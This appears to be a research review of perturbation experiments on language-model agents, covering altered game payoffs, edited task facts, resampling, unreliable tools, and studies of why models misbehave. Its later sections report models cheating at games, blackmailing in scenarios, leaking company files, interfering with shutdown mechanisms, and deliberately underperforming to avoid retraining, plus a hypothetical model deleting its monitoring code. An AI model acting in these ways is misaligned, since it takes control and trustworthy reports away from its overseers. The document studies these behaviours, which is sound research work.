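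Matches against a simple program that alternated between defecting and cooperating are a better test, because nothing the model did could change the program's next move. In the original game, always defecting against this program earns 64 points, the maximum. In the altered game, always defecting earns 48, always cooperating earns 56, and matching the program's move every time earns 64. R1 averaged 62.6 points in the original game and 47.8 in the altered one. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking fell from 63.4 to 48.8. Both altered-game scores are close to the 48 points earned by always defecting. No model averaged more than 58 points in the altered game with any of the prompts. The altered game is harder partly because the best strategy requires predicting the program's next move, but even a model that couldn't do this would have done better by always cooperating.

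The researchers also tried to change only the names of the moves, to "stag" and "hare", but those results are unreliable. Several models reportedly earned 96 points each against copies of themselves, but two players who always cooperate can earn only 64 each under the stated payoffs. The games may have used the altered payoffs by mistake.

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the researchers tripled the points at stake when Paper meets Rock. The safest strategy is a random mix that no opponent can exploit. If the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors are *r*, *p* and *s*, an opponent's three moves must all earn zero on average:

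*s* − 3*p* = 0, 3*r* − *s* = 0, *p* − *r* = 0.

The solution is to play Scissors three fifths of the time and Rock and Paper a fifth of the time each. Scissors is the most frequent choice, even though its points have not changed, because Paper now earns more when it beats Rock. This gives opponents a reason to play Paper, which Scissors beats.

Many models still played each move about a third of the time, as in the ordinary game. An opponent who noticed could play Paper every round and win two thirds of a point per round on average, or 16 points over a 24-round match. Two models that both make this mistake still average zero against each other, as two perfect players would, so researchers have to look at how often a model plays each move to detect the mistake. When researchers reversed which move beats which, the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models adapted fairly well, while Mistral Large and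 R1 became less consistent.

### Habit, misreading or a different aim

Georgousis and colleagues attribute these failures partly to memorised patterns. Playing all three moves equally often after the points have changed looks like a habit from the ordinary game. The Prisoner's Dilemma results could have other explanations. A model may misread the table or fail to predict its opponent. The reported limit of 50 output tokens would also leave a model little room to reason in writing. Or a model may understand the payoffs and be cautious, because defecting in the altered game guarantees at least 2 points and cooperating guarantees only 1.

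The experimenter can check whether the model misread the game by asking, in separate runs, how many points each outcome gives and which move is best against a player who is certain to cooperate. If the model answers correctly, the experimenter can replace "cooperate" and "defect" with meaningless words. Better play under the new names would suggest that memorised associations with the old ones had affected the model's choices.

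To test for caution, the experimenter can raise the reward for mutual cooperation in the altered game from 6 points to 12. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the other player cooperates more than one time in nine, instead of one in three. A cautious model should cooperate more often, while a model playing from habit should not change. Telling the model that the other player has already cooperated removes the risk. If the model still defects and can state the payoffs correctly, it must be playing from habit or pursuing something other than its own score, such as finishing ahead of the other player.

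The newest model in the game study is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, so the results don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would fail in the same way. If they did, misreading the game would be a less likely explanation, because current models can easily work out a table with four outcomes. Defaults, labels and context cues still changed the choices of the newer models in the shopping experiments. A stronger model can therefore still be sensitive to how a shop presents its products, although some of that sensitivity is a reasonable response to information.

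## Changing the facts partway through a task

An agent can take eight or more steps to handle one refund, and an experimenter can change a fact at any of them. Suppose the refund agent opens the order record (step 1), reads the policy (2), works out that the kettle came back after 12 days (3), writes "eligible" in its notes (4), checks how the customer paid (5), offers the refund (6), gets a yes (7) and issues the payment (8). If the record says 41 days at step 1, the agent bases every later step on that number and refuses the refund. If the experimenter instead changes the record to 41 days just before step 8, the agent will probably still issue the payment.

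A late edit can fail to change the agent's decision for different reasons. The agent may never read the new date, since nothing prompts it to reopen the record. It may read the date but rely on its own notes, or it may notice the conflict and pay because it has already made the offer. To separate these cases, the experimenter can add a courier's scan showing 41 days, placed between steps 7 and 8 so that the agent has to read it. If the agent still pays, the experimenter can also correct the notes, and then remove the offer. The change that stops the payment suggests what the agent was relying on.

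### Where the edit goes

| Place | Example | What a changed decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instructions | The deadline is 60 days instead of 30 | The agent applies the stated rule |
| Observation | The order lookup returns 41 days | The agent uses what its tools return |
| Memory | A saved note says the customer had three refunds this month | The agent relies on information from earlier sessions |
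| Written reasoning | "12 days" becomes "41 days" in the agent's working | The written reasoning affects the decision |
| State just before an action | A courier's scan arrives before the payment | The agent can still change course |

Where an edit is made can matter more than what kind of edit it is. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 25 professional tasks and 25 software tasks in *AgentPerturb*. They edited the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. In each place they removed something, added something irrelevant or inserted an error. On average the edits cut scores by 22 percent on the professional tasks and 26 percent on the software tasks. Two edits to the same place were more likely to damage the same tasks than two edits of the same kind in different places. Edits to the procedures did the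 most harm in the professional tasks, while removing details from the user's request did the most harm in the software tasks, so weak points found in one kind of work may not apply to another.

### Replaying the history or letting the task run on

An experimenter who edits step 5 of a task has to decide what happens afterwards. In a replay, the model reads the same record of steps 1 to 4, then either the original or the edited step 5, and produces only its next action. Since nothing else changes, any difference in that action beyond the noise is the direct effect of the edit.

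In a live run, the environment responds and the agent continues until the task ends. If a return is late, the agent might ask why, learn that the customer was in the hospital, and approve it. The final approval rate then includes the effect of the customer's reply. A shop wants to know this overall rate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the date.

A frozen situation also makes it practical to try many edits. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues tested small language models as drivers on a simulated motorway. They stopped the simulator at one moment and varied what the model read about it. The prompt could include or omit the cars' position, speed, acceleration and lane, as long as at least one remained, which gives 15 combinations. The readings could be exact or noisy, the details ordered or shuffled,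 the worked examples present or absent, and the requested driving style cautious or aggressive. These four choices bring the total to 15 × 16 = 240 possible prompts for a single moment, so they used a search program that concentrates on promising combinations.

For each prompt the program tried, the model chose five times among five actions, such as braking or changing lane. In the fullest search, the five choices included at least three different actions on about 60 percent of the prompts for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 percent for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24 percent for Qwen 3 8B. These figures measure how much each model's choices varied on the same prompt, which is useful to an engineer deciding when to hand over to a safer controller. They don't measure how many decisions were wrong. A driver who can't tell how fast the other cars are going has a good reason to slow down, so some of these edits should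 change the decision.

More disruption doesn't always make performance worse. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied one difficulty at a time for newer models. GPT-5.2 kept nearly perfect accuracy when it was moved to a new place every ten steps, but did worse when it was moved at some intermediate frequencies. Testing only one level of disruption could easily lead an experimenter to the wrong conclusion.

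### When the history supplies the missing fact

A replay can also mislead if the original fact still appears elsewhere in the history. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it used live websites. At each step the model read a summary of the page, a list of the available actions and up to three of its own earlier steps. The researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of the action list at steps where it had chosen a valid action.

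The corruption changed the choice only when the list was the model's only source for it. In about half of the steps, the model had used the same page element before, and it recovered the element from its history. The refund agent's note at step 4 could hide the influence of the order record in the same way.

Aghzal and colleagues also removed the chosen action from the list and let the agent carry on. In 38 percent of cases, the agent then invented an action that wasn't available. One step later, the original and edited runs chose the same action only 28 percent of the time, and the wording of the pages they had reached overlapped by only about half. Some of this divergence was unavoidable, because the edit forced a different first action and even two unedited runs would differ somewhat. Because of the divergence, experimenters can't compare the two live runs step by step, but they can still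 compare how the runs end.

### Redrawing one action

Resampling measures how much a single step contributed to the outcome. The experimenter keeps a task's history up to some point and has the model continue from there many times. Suppose a customer returned a kettle after 41 days, and in one run the refund agent looked at the customer's past orders at step 4 and eventually approved the refund by mistake. The experimenter would calculate step 4's contribution as follows.

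1. Keep the history up to and including step 4, and have the agent finish the task 100 times. It approves the refund in 45 runs.
2. Keep the history only up to step 3, so that the agent has to choose step 4 again, and have it finish another 100 times. It approves the refund in 25 runs.
3. Subtract the second rate from the first. Keeping the action raises wrongful approvals by 45 − 25 = 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 33.
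4. Do the same for the other steps and compare the results.

In symbols, if *m* is the outcome, *x* the opening prompt and *A*₀ to *A*ᵢ the actions so far, the importance of action *A*ᵢ is

E[*m* | *x*, *A*₀, …, *A*ᵢ] − E[*m* | *x*, *A*₀, …, *A*ᵢ₋₁].

The 20 points understate the effect of looking at past orders, because the agent can make the same choice again when step 4 is redrawn. Suppose it does so in half of the redrawn runs. Those runs should end in approval about 45 percent of the time, so the other half must do so about 5 percent of the time to give the average of 25 percent. The full difference is then 40 points. In general, if the agent repeats the action with probability *q*, and the approval rates with and without it are *a* and *b*, the importance is (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*). An action that the agent almost always takes, such as reading the policy, will therefore score close to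 zero even if the whole decision depends on it.

### Games with a priced hint

Gerson and Aditya used resampling on commercial models in a two-week project that cost about $3,000. The models played noughts and crosses on a large board, or chess, against a computer opponent too strong for them. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss deducted 1. The agent could spend points on a hint that gave the best next move, or it could cheat. The researchers varied the number of points deducted for the hint and ran each version 20 times.

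GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all bought fewer hints and cheated more as the price of a hint rose. At a price of 11 points, a player who buys one hint and wins ends up with −1, the same as a loser, and these three models almost never bought one. The price therefore worked as a positive control. Three weaker models, o3-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, often bought the hint even at 11 points, so their choices are weak evidence of how they weighed honesty against points. A player who cared only about points would cheat at every price, so something else must have counted against cheating for the stronger models when the price was low.

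To find where o3's runs diverged, Gerson and Aditya took two runs that ended in cheating and two that ended with a hint, and resampled each action 20 times. In the runs that ended in cheating, the most important action was an early attempt to read the opponent's program. In the runs that ended with a hint, it was starting the practice game. The attempt failed, so o3 can't have cheated more because of anything it learned from the program.

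With 20 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points when the rates are near 50 percent, so one large jump among a dozen actions could be chance. Finding the same fork in all four runs is better evidence, which Gerson and Aditya call moderate. It is also unclear whether the action itself or the reasoning that led to it mattered, because keeping an action also keeps its reasoning. The same method found no clear turning point for GPT-5.

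They also found that telling a model about an event can have a weaker effect than letting it happen. o3 and GPT-5 bought more hints and cheated more in the real game after losing a practice game than after winning one. When the prompt merely stated the result of the practice game, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. Playing the game also shows the model how its opponent moves, so the two versions differ in information as well as vividness. Still, an experimenter who puts a fact in the opening instructions and finds no effect should also try letting the agent discover it.

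### Redrawing sentences of reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to single sentences of a model's written reasoning in *Thought Branches*. They had four open reasoning models act as company agents in a scenario that sometimes led them to blackmail an employee. For each sentence in a run, they regenerated the text from that point 100 times, then compared the outcomes when the original sentence was kept with those when it was replaced by one with a different meaning. Excluding replacements with the same meaning avoids diluting the measured effect with cases where the agent repeats its choice.

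The model may still express the deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept redrawing until it stayed away, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then measured the effect on the outcome using only runs in which the idea never came back. Their measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log [*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)],

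where the sum covers every outcome *a*. It is zero when the two sets are identical. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. The simpler measure, which allows an idea to return, had made all kinds of sentence look about equally important.

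Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt about the plan. They wrote some sentences by hand, took others from different runs or models, and sampled the rest from the same model at the same point, keeping those with the right meaning. Sentences from the first two sources usually had little effect on the final decision, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly reversed a thought that didn't fit what it had just written. The model's own sentences may also mention details of the case that stock sentences lack, so part of their advantage could come from better content. Either way, when a handwritten edit doesn't change the decision, that is weak evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter.

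Another experiment shows that an early fact can keep its influence after it is removed. The researchers gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and had the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, so the hint seems to have influenced many small choices along the way. Deleting the hint later didn't undo those choices, much as correcting the order record at step 8 doesn't undo what the refund agent has already written.

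### An earlier answer in view

A model's earlier answer can also change how it reacts to a new fact. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, four models divided a recommendation between two patients who needed the same treatment. Person A had an 85 percent chance of success and Person B a slightly lower one, and either would gain about 20 years of healthy life. The researchers instructed the models to focus on clinical factors, then added one sentence about a social difference, such as B being the main carer for a family member. In one setup, the model received this sentence just after answering, with its answer still visible. In the other, it received the whole case, including the extra sentence, in a fresh conversation.

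Whether the model could see its earlier answer or started a fresh conversation made a significant difference in 16 of 32 comparisons across models and attributes. Chance alone would produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the recommendation moved further towards B when the model could see its earlier answer. The main exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which moved further in the fresh conversation in four of its five significant comparisons, possibly because seeing its first answer anchored it.

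Answers did not shift measurably when the follow-up repeated the case word for word, said there was no further clinical information, or mentioned whether a case number was odd or even. The researchers suggest that the model treats a sentence added after its answer as one that is supposed to matter. This fits the finding that more charged wording, such as "disadvantaged" instead of "lower-income", often produced a larger shift.

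The two patients were also nearly tied in expected benefit. The shifts shrank when the gap grew from 0.5 to 1.25 years and vanished at 5 years. The extra sentence should not have mattered under the clinical standard in the instructions, but using a social reason to break a near tie is a much smaller fault than overriding a clear medical difference.

### Rewordings that take effect later

An edit to the opening request may alter the result even when it leaves the first action unchanged. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested ten models on three sets of questions, two in mathematics and one that requires combining facts from several documents. They either reworded each question, by paraphrasing it or substituting synonyms, or changed its presentation, by altering the order or layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. Both kinds of edit were meant to preserve the correct answer. Among edits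 matched for size, rewording changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, question set and method.

They then examined 1,800 runs of another model, Qwen2.5-14B. Rewordings and changes in presentation altered its first step by about the same amount. From the second step on, rewordings moved its reasoning further from the original run, and the divergence lasted 0.17 steps longer on average. A test that replayed the history and checked only the first action would miss this later difference.

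The size of the gap is uncertain, because the study's own checks give much weaker results. On Qwen2.5-14B, which Zhang and Guo kept out of the main analysis, the gap in final answers was only about 1 point on the tasks where they had predicted it. When a second model re-marked a sample of the decisions, rewordings did worse in 20 of 36 combinations, barely more than half. In the main group of models, the longer divergence was significant for only one of the three sets of questions, which was one of the two mathematics sets.

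Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question by accident, in which case a different answer would be correct. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote them, and a slightly larger one checked that they preserved the meaning.

### Whether the action follows the decisive field

Jia designed a test in which a program determines the correct action for an edited case before each run and keeps it out of the prompt. The model reads the case, which has fields such as reasons, memories and vetoes, and replies with one of six action codes: choose A, choose B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or invalid. Scoring compares only the model's code with the target code, so a plausible explanation doesn't affect the score. In 57,816 scored records from seven collections of text, the agent with all its fields intact followed the targets far better than a version that lacked the fields and chose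 more randomly.

In further tests on four open models, removing all the structured fields lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points on average, and substituting decisive information from another case lowered it by 90. Removing only the field that was supposed to be decisive lowered it by 4 points, probably because enough of the information remained elsewhere, as it did in the web agent's history. When Jia removed the decisive information more thoroughly, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 99.8 to 3.7 percent.

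GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max also scored 100 percent when they received only the decisive field, but that field contained the action code, as if the refund record said "action: refuse" instead of "returned after 41 days". A perfect score therefore shows that the model can find and copy an instruction, which takes much less judgment than working out what a fact implies. The models also did not reliably check that the instruction belonged to the case. When Jia inserted a field from another case, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 95.8 percent of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3 percent.

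A related score did predict success on real software problems. Six models read 300 bug reports and suggested which file needed changing. An answer counted as a success if the right file was among the first three suggestions. Jia measured the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor based on the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers and other standard information had an AUC of 0.873. Adding the state-binding score raised it to 0.935, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 12.7 to 6.5 percent. This is a useful gain, but only for finding the file, which is easier than repairing the bug.

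### Tools that stop being reliable

Facts about an agent's own tools can also change during a session. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, with only one group working reliably at any time. The reliable group changed without warning after turn 15. After turn 40, each run branched into three versions. In the first, the current group stayed reliable, as a control. In the second, the group from the start of the session became reliable again. In the third, a group that had never worked before became reliable. The table gives the percentage of turns after the branch in which the agent completed the task.

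| Model | No change | Back to the original group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

GPT-5.5 did well by calling several groups in the same turn, but this lowers Ye's main score. The score multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so an agent that always tried all three groups would complete every task and still score only 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 after two changes. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14. When the prompt included an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure, its score rose to 0.86. DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models improved little. GPT-5.5 could evidently track the changes and had been calling extra groups as a precaution, which is reasonable when extra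 calls use few resources.

A tool that returns a wrong answer is harder to detect than the failing tools in Ye's test, which report the failure. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the web search results given to 14 models. On questions the models could answer correctly without searching, they adopted a plausible false answer 56 percent of the time. For stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was between 33 and 40 percent. Trusting a search over memory makes sense for facts that change, but several models also gave up the correct answer to which animal first orbited the Earth. Wrong calculations had much more influence when they came from the model's own tool than when the user supplied them.

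Whether an agent notices an unusable tool result can depend on a single word in that result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), every tool call returned something unusable. The models never presented an invented value as the tool's answer when the result had the status "error", but they did so 45.3 percent of the time when the status was "ok" and the value was missing, stale or garbled. Adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also found that silent failures are the hardest for agents to handle.

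*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received misleading feedback with matched agents that received none. Persistently misleading feedback could leave an agent worse off than no feedback, but the agent could recover if later evidence exposed the error. An experimenter can test this with the refund agent by having one lookup return the wrong date and a later one return the right date, then checking which date the agent uses.

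Agents seldom mention that anything is wrong. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed the edited one. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be mistaken. The most common error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the end. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these runs might have failed without the edit, but that doesn't explain why the model so readily passed on wrong values.

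## Experiments on why models misbehave

When a model does something harmful, its developer needs to know why, because confusion and bad intent call for different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

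A perturbation test can help distinguish between the two explanations when they predict different reactions to an edit. Suppose the refund agent also sorts the shop's email, and it files as spam an employee's message recommending that the shop replace the agent. An experimenter could change the message to recommend replacing the shop's printer. If the agent still files it as spam, the agent is probably just bad at recognising spam. If the agent now delivers it, the threat of being replaced probably influenced its original decision.

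### Twelve possible influences on misconduct

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute applied this idea on a large scale. In each of their 11 simulated workplaces, a model could engage in unsanctioned behaviour, meaning behaviour that breaks a norm or goes against what people intended. In some workplaces the model could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the model. In others it could leak information, fail to report a security incident or recommend using a copy of itself that cheats. Another language model then judged whether the behaviour had occurred, using a written description for each workplace.

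The researchers varied 12 features and called six of them strategic because those six change what an agent with its own goals could gain or lose by misbehaving.

| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| The prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions about avoiding actions people would disapprove of |
| The model's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
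| People may replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Misbehaving would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
| Its reasoning is private | Label placed around its reasoning |

They drew the features at random for each run and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They estimated the effects by fitting their logistic regression with Bayesian methods, which start with a broad range of possible values for each effect and use the data to narrow it.

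They then compared how well each group of features predicted misbehaviour. Let *A* be the improvement in the regression's fit from adding only the strategic features, *B* the improvement from adding only the non-strategic ones, and *C* the improvement from adding all twelve. The strategic share is

(*A* − *B* + *C*)/(2*C*).

This is the average of the share that the strategic features contribute when added first, *A*/*C*, and the share they contribute when added last, (*C* − *B*)/*C*. If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the shares are 60 and 50 percent, and the average is 55 percent.

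For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half, and most models fell between 30 and 70 percent. UK AISI concludes in its summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that models act somewhat as if they were pursuing goals at odds with their users'. It cautions that the even split is partly arbitrary, because other features might have given a different one.

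The split also depends on how strongly the researchers presented each feature. Goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs of a scenario, while the cues about whether misbehaving would work were usually subtler. Similarly, comparing a month-late return with a mildly polite message wouldn't show whether lateness generally matters more than politeness.

Giving the model a goal, or making its goal conflict with people's, multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to 14, or a rate of 50 percent to 60. Of the clear effects these features had on a particular model in a particular workplace, 92 percent were increases. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one scenario, as it might in the insider-trading experiment, where a company's name alone had a large effect.

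Instructions to avoid actions people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure, had some of the largest effects in the study. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for the consequences, though the models may have overlooked the subtle wording.

More capable models did not have a higher or lower strategic share, but they tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, especially Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Part of this trend may reflect caution. In one workplace, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. The Claude 4.5 models almost never misbehaved without a goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the email was not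 sent, though after reading the transcripts they thought the models might have had harmless reasons for asking.

The Claude 4.5 models also remarked most often that they might be in a test. Goal conflict raised the odds of such remarks, at most about doubling them, so suspicion could explain some of goal conflict's effect on behaviour. Even without suspicion, the cause would be unclear because, as the Institute notes, a model may misbehave more under goal conflict because it is pursuing its own goal, or because the conflict draws its attention to the opportunity.

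### Disclosing a company's secret

Aditya and Gerson studied a single decision in more depth. They asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to make a company's email to investors as persuasive as possible before it was sent automatically. The company's files included a legal review showing that its largest client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority. The model added a warning about this to the email in 65 percent of runs. Many people would approve of the warning, but a company would still want to know what prompts a model to reveal the company's internal documents.

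When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with harmless content, the model never added a warning. They then edited the possible reasons for disclosure one at a time.

| Edit | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the process is automated and rarely checked | 51% |
| The review says investors face no financial risk | 54% |
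| The review says the company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| The prompt says disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |

Only a combination of several edits brought the rate down to about 3 percent. The model therefore seems to have had several reasons for disclosing the surveillance, and ethical concerns seem to have been the main one. But tracking vehicles is also less likely to be illegal or to embarrass investors, so some of the 30-point fall may be due to legal and investor concerns.

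The smaller effects are less certain. The researchers later questioned the model about 70 runs in which it had warned investors, which suggests they ran each version about 100 times. With that many runs, a difference between two versions has a standard error of almost 7 points, so any of the last four changes in the table could be due to chance.

Changing the country had a larger effect once the researchers removed other reasons to disclose. After they removed several, moving the company to Sweden lowered disclosure from 18 to 13 percent. When they also removed signs that the company was misleading investors, the same move lowered it from 19 to 3 percent. Aditya and Gerson suggest that those signs had been enough reason for the model to disclose, whatever the country. There were few runs, so this is weak evidence of an interaction, but it is a good reason to test edits in combination.

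The effect of legality was hard to predict. In a similar scenario, the client used the product to move people away from land it wanted for government building projects. A general statement that this was lawful cut disclosure from 62 to 33 percent, while an assessment citing particular laws cut it only to 46 percent. Aditya and Gerson could not explain why the more detailed assurance had a smaller effect.

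Changing the email's recipient had the largest effect among the versions that kept the surveillance material. The model disclosed the surveillance 88 percent of the time when the email went to the company's board, 65 percent for new investors and 56 percent for a company planning to buy it. The rate fell to 29 percent for a reporter, 23 percent for a regulator, 16 percent for an internal newsletter and 11 percent for landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was mainly protecting people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information. If it had simply objected to the surveillance, it should have disclosed it at similar rates to all recipients.

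Confidentiality could also explain much of this pattern. A board is entitled to see its own company's legal review, while sending the findings to a reporter would be a leak. A model that objected strongly to the surveillance might still hesitate to leak them. The experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the investor as the recipient and changing only whether the investor still has money to lose.

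In the email task, the model behaved almost the same whether or not it made remarks about being tested, so open suspicion probably doesn't explain the results. But it made such remarks in fewer than 10 percent of runs, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

### Resisting shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 models simple tasks in an environment that could shut them down before they finished. In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing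 instructions, than in the user's message. Some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials even when explicitly told not to.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated an earlier version of this experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was partway through a set of maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They ran each of five variants 1,000 times. In the first four, they recorded how often the model immediately asked for the next problem, and in the last, how often it complied.

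| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| A shutdown may happen, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the problems | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than complying as resistance, including trying to hand in the answers early, so the 7 percent doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

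Rajamanoharan and Nanda inferred that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. The model's reasoning often included the idea that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Critics reply that when an instruction stops a behavior, the motive behind it may remain, just as a hungry person who obeys a sign saying "do not eat" is still hungry. Almost any goal gives a model a reason to stay running, since it can't finish a task after it has shut down. On this view, the model acts on that reason in the first version, and the clearer instruction only outweighs it.

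This objection applies less to the version where shutdown comes after the task, because that version removes the conflict between the two instructions instead of ranking them. A model that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist shutdown even after finishing the problems. All three models complied, which is evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake. Their compliance isn't evidence against the critics' main concern that a model will resist whenever shutdown threatens unfinished work.

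Nanda accepts that models can reason this way, but finds it less worrying when the goal comes from the user and the user can say what takes priority. The critics doubt that such instructions will be enough on long tasks, where nobody can foresee and forbid every harmful step that would help a model finish. Nanda and the critics disagree mainly about how well instructions will control future models, which this experiment can't settle.

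The published results also limit how much ambiguity can explain. Some models interfered in nearly every trial despite an explicit instruction not to, although forbidding interference is not quite the same as saying that shutdown matters more than the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the original team's clarified instructions worked less well than their own. Someone would have to give Rajamanoharan and Nanda's instructions to the models that resisted most to learn whether unclear wording also explains the remaining resistance.

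### Deliberately doing badly on a test

A similar dispute concerns models that fail an easy test on purpose. Gerson and Aditya, whom Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised, gave DeepSeek's R1 ten arithmetic questions and a document saying that if it scored above 50 percent, the developers would not release it and would train it to forget arithmetic. R1 scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of runs. When they instead told it that low scores would be penalised, it scored that badly in only about 1 percent of runs, so it could clearly do the arithmetic.

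R1 may have wanted to be deployed or to keep its knowledge. But it also read in the prompt that the researchers wanted "to determine whether you can be deployed", and in its reasoning it often treated this as a request for a low score. Gerson and Aditya therefore made two sets of edits to clarify what the researchers wanted. In both, they removed the sentence about deployment and made the document longer. In one, they also labelled the passage about consequences as for developers only. In the other, they moved that passage to a record of past changes and added a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it during the test.

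With these edits, R1 underperformed in only about 6 and 4 percent of runs, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 percent to zero. Gerson and Aditya concluded that both models had underperformed because they were confused about what the researchers wanted.

The edits changed too many things at once to establish this. A longer document makes the threat less prominent. The label also told models to ignore the passage, which could have worked even on a model that understood the researchers' wishes but underperformed to avoid the training. The two sets of edits also shared two changes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. When the researchers left the threat alone and added only the sentence about measuring R1's full ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. That sentence may not have made their wishes clear, but the result is also consistent with a model that understood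 it and gave more weight to the threat.

Bronson Schoen objected to the conclusion in the discussion under *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson's account of the experiment. Schoen was the lead author on an earlier, larger study of o3 in this kind of scenario. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would prevent deployment or remove its knowledge, but not when it would have certain other consequences. If o3 had been confused about whether the researchers wanted a low score, it should have underperformed in those cases too.

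Aditya and Gerson replied that only the consequences about deployment conflicted with a prompt about deployment, so only those consequences would cause the confusion. Schoen then shared results from prompts that did not mention deployment, with 200 runs of each version. With many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but it did not measurably underperform for any of the control consequences.

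Aditya and Gerson accepted that these results answered their objection and said they regretted wording their conclusion so strongly. They still count their own edits as evidence of confusion, because they developed the edits on R1 and then applied them to o3 unchanged. Schoen gives this evidence little weight, since an experimenter can almost always find some edit that makes misbehaviour disappear.

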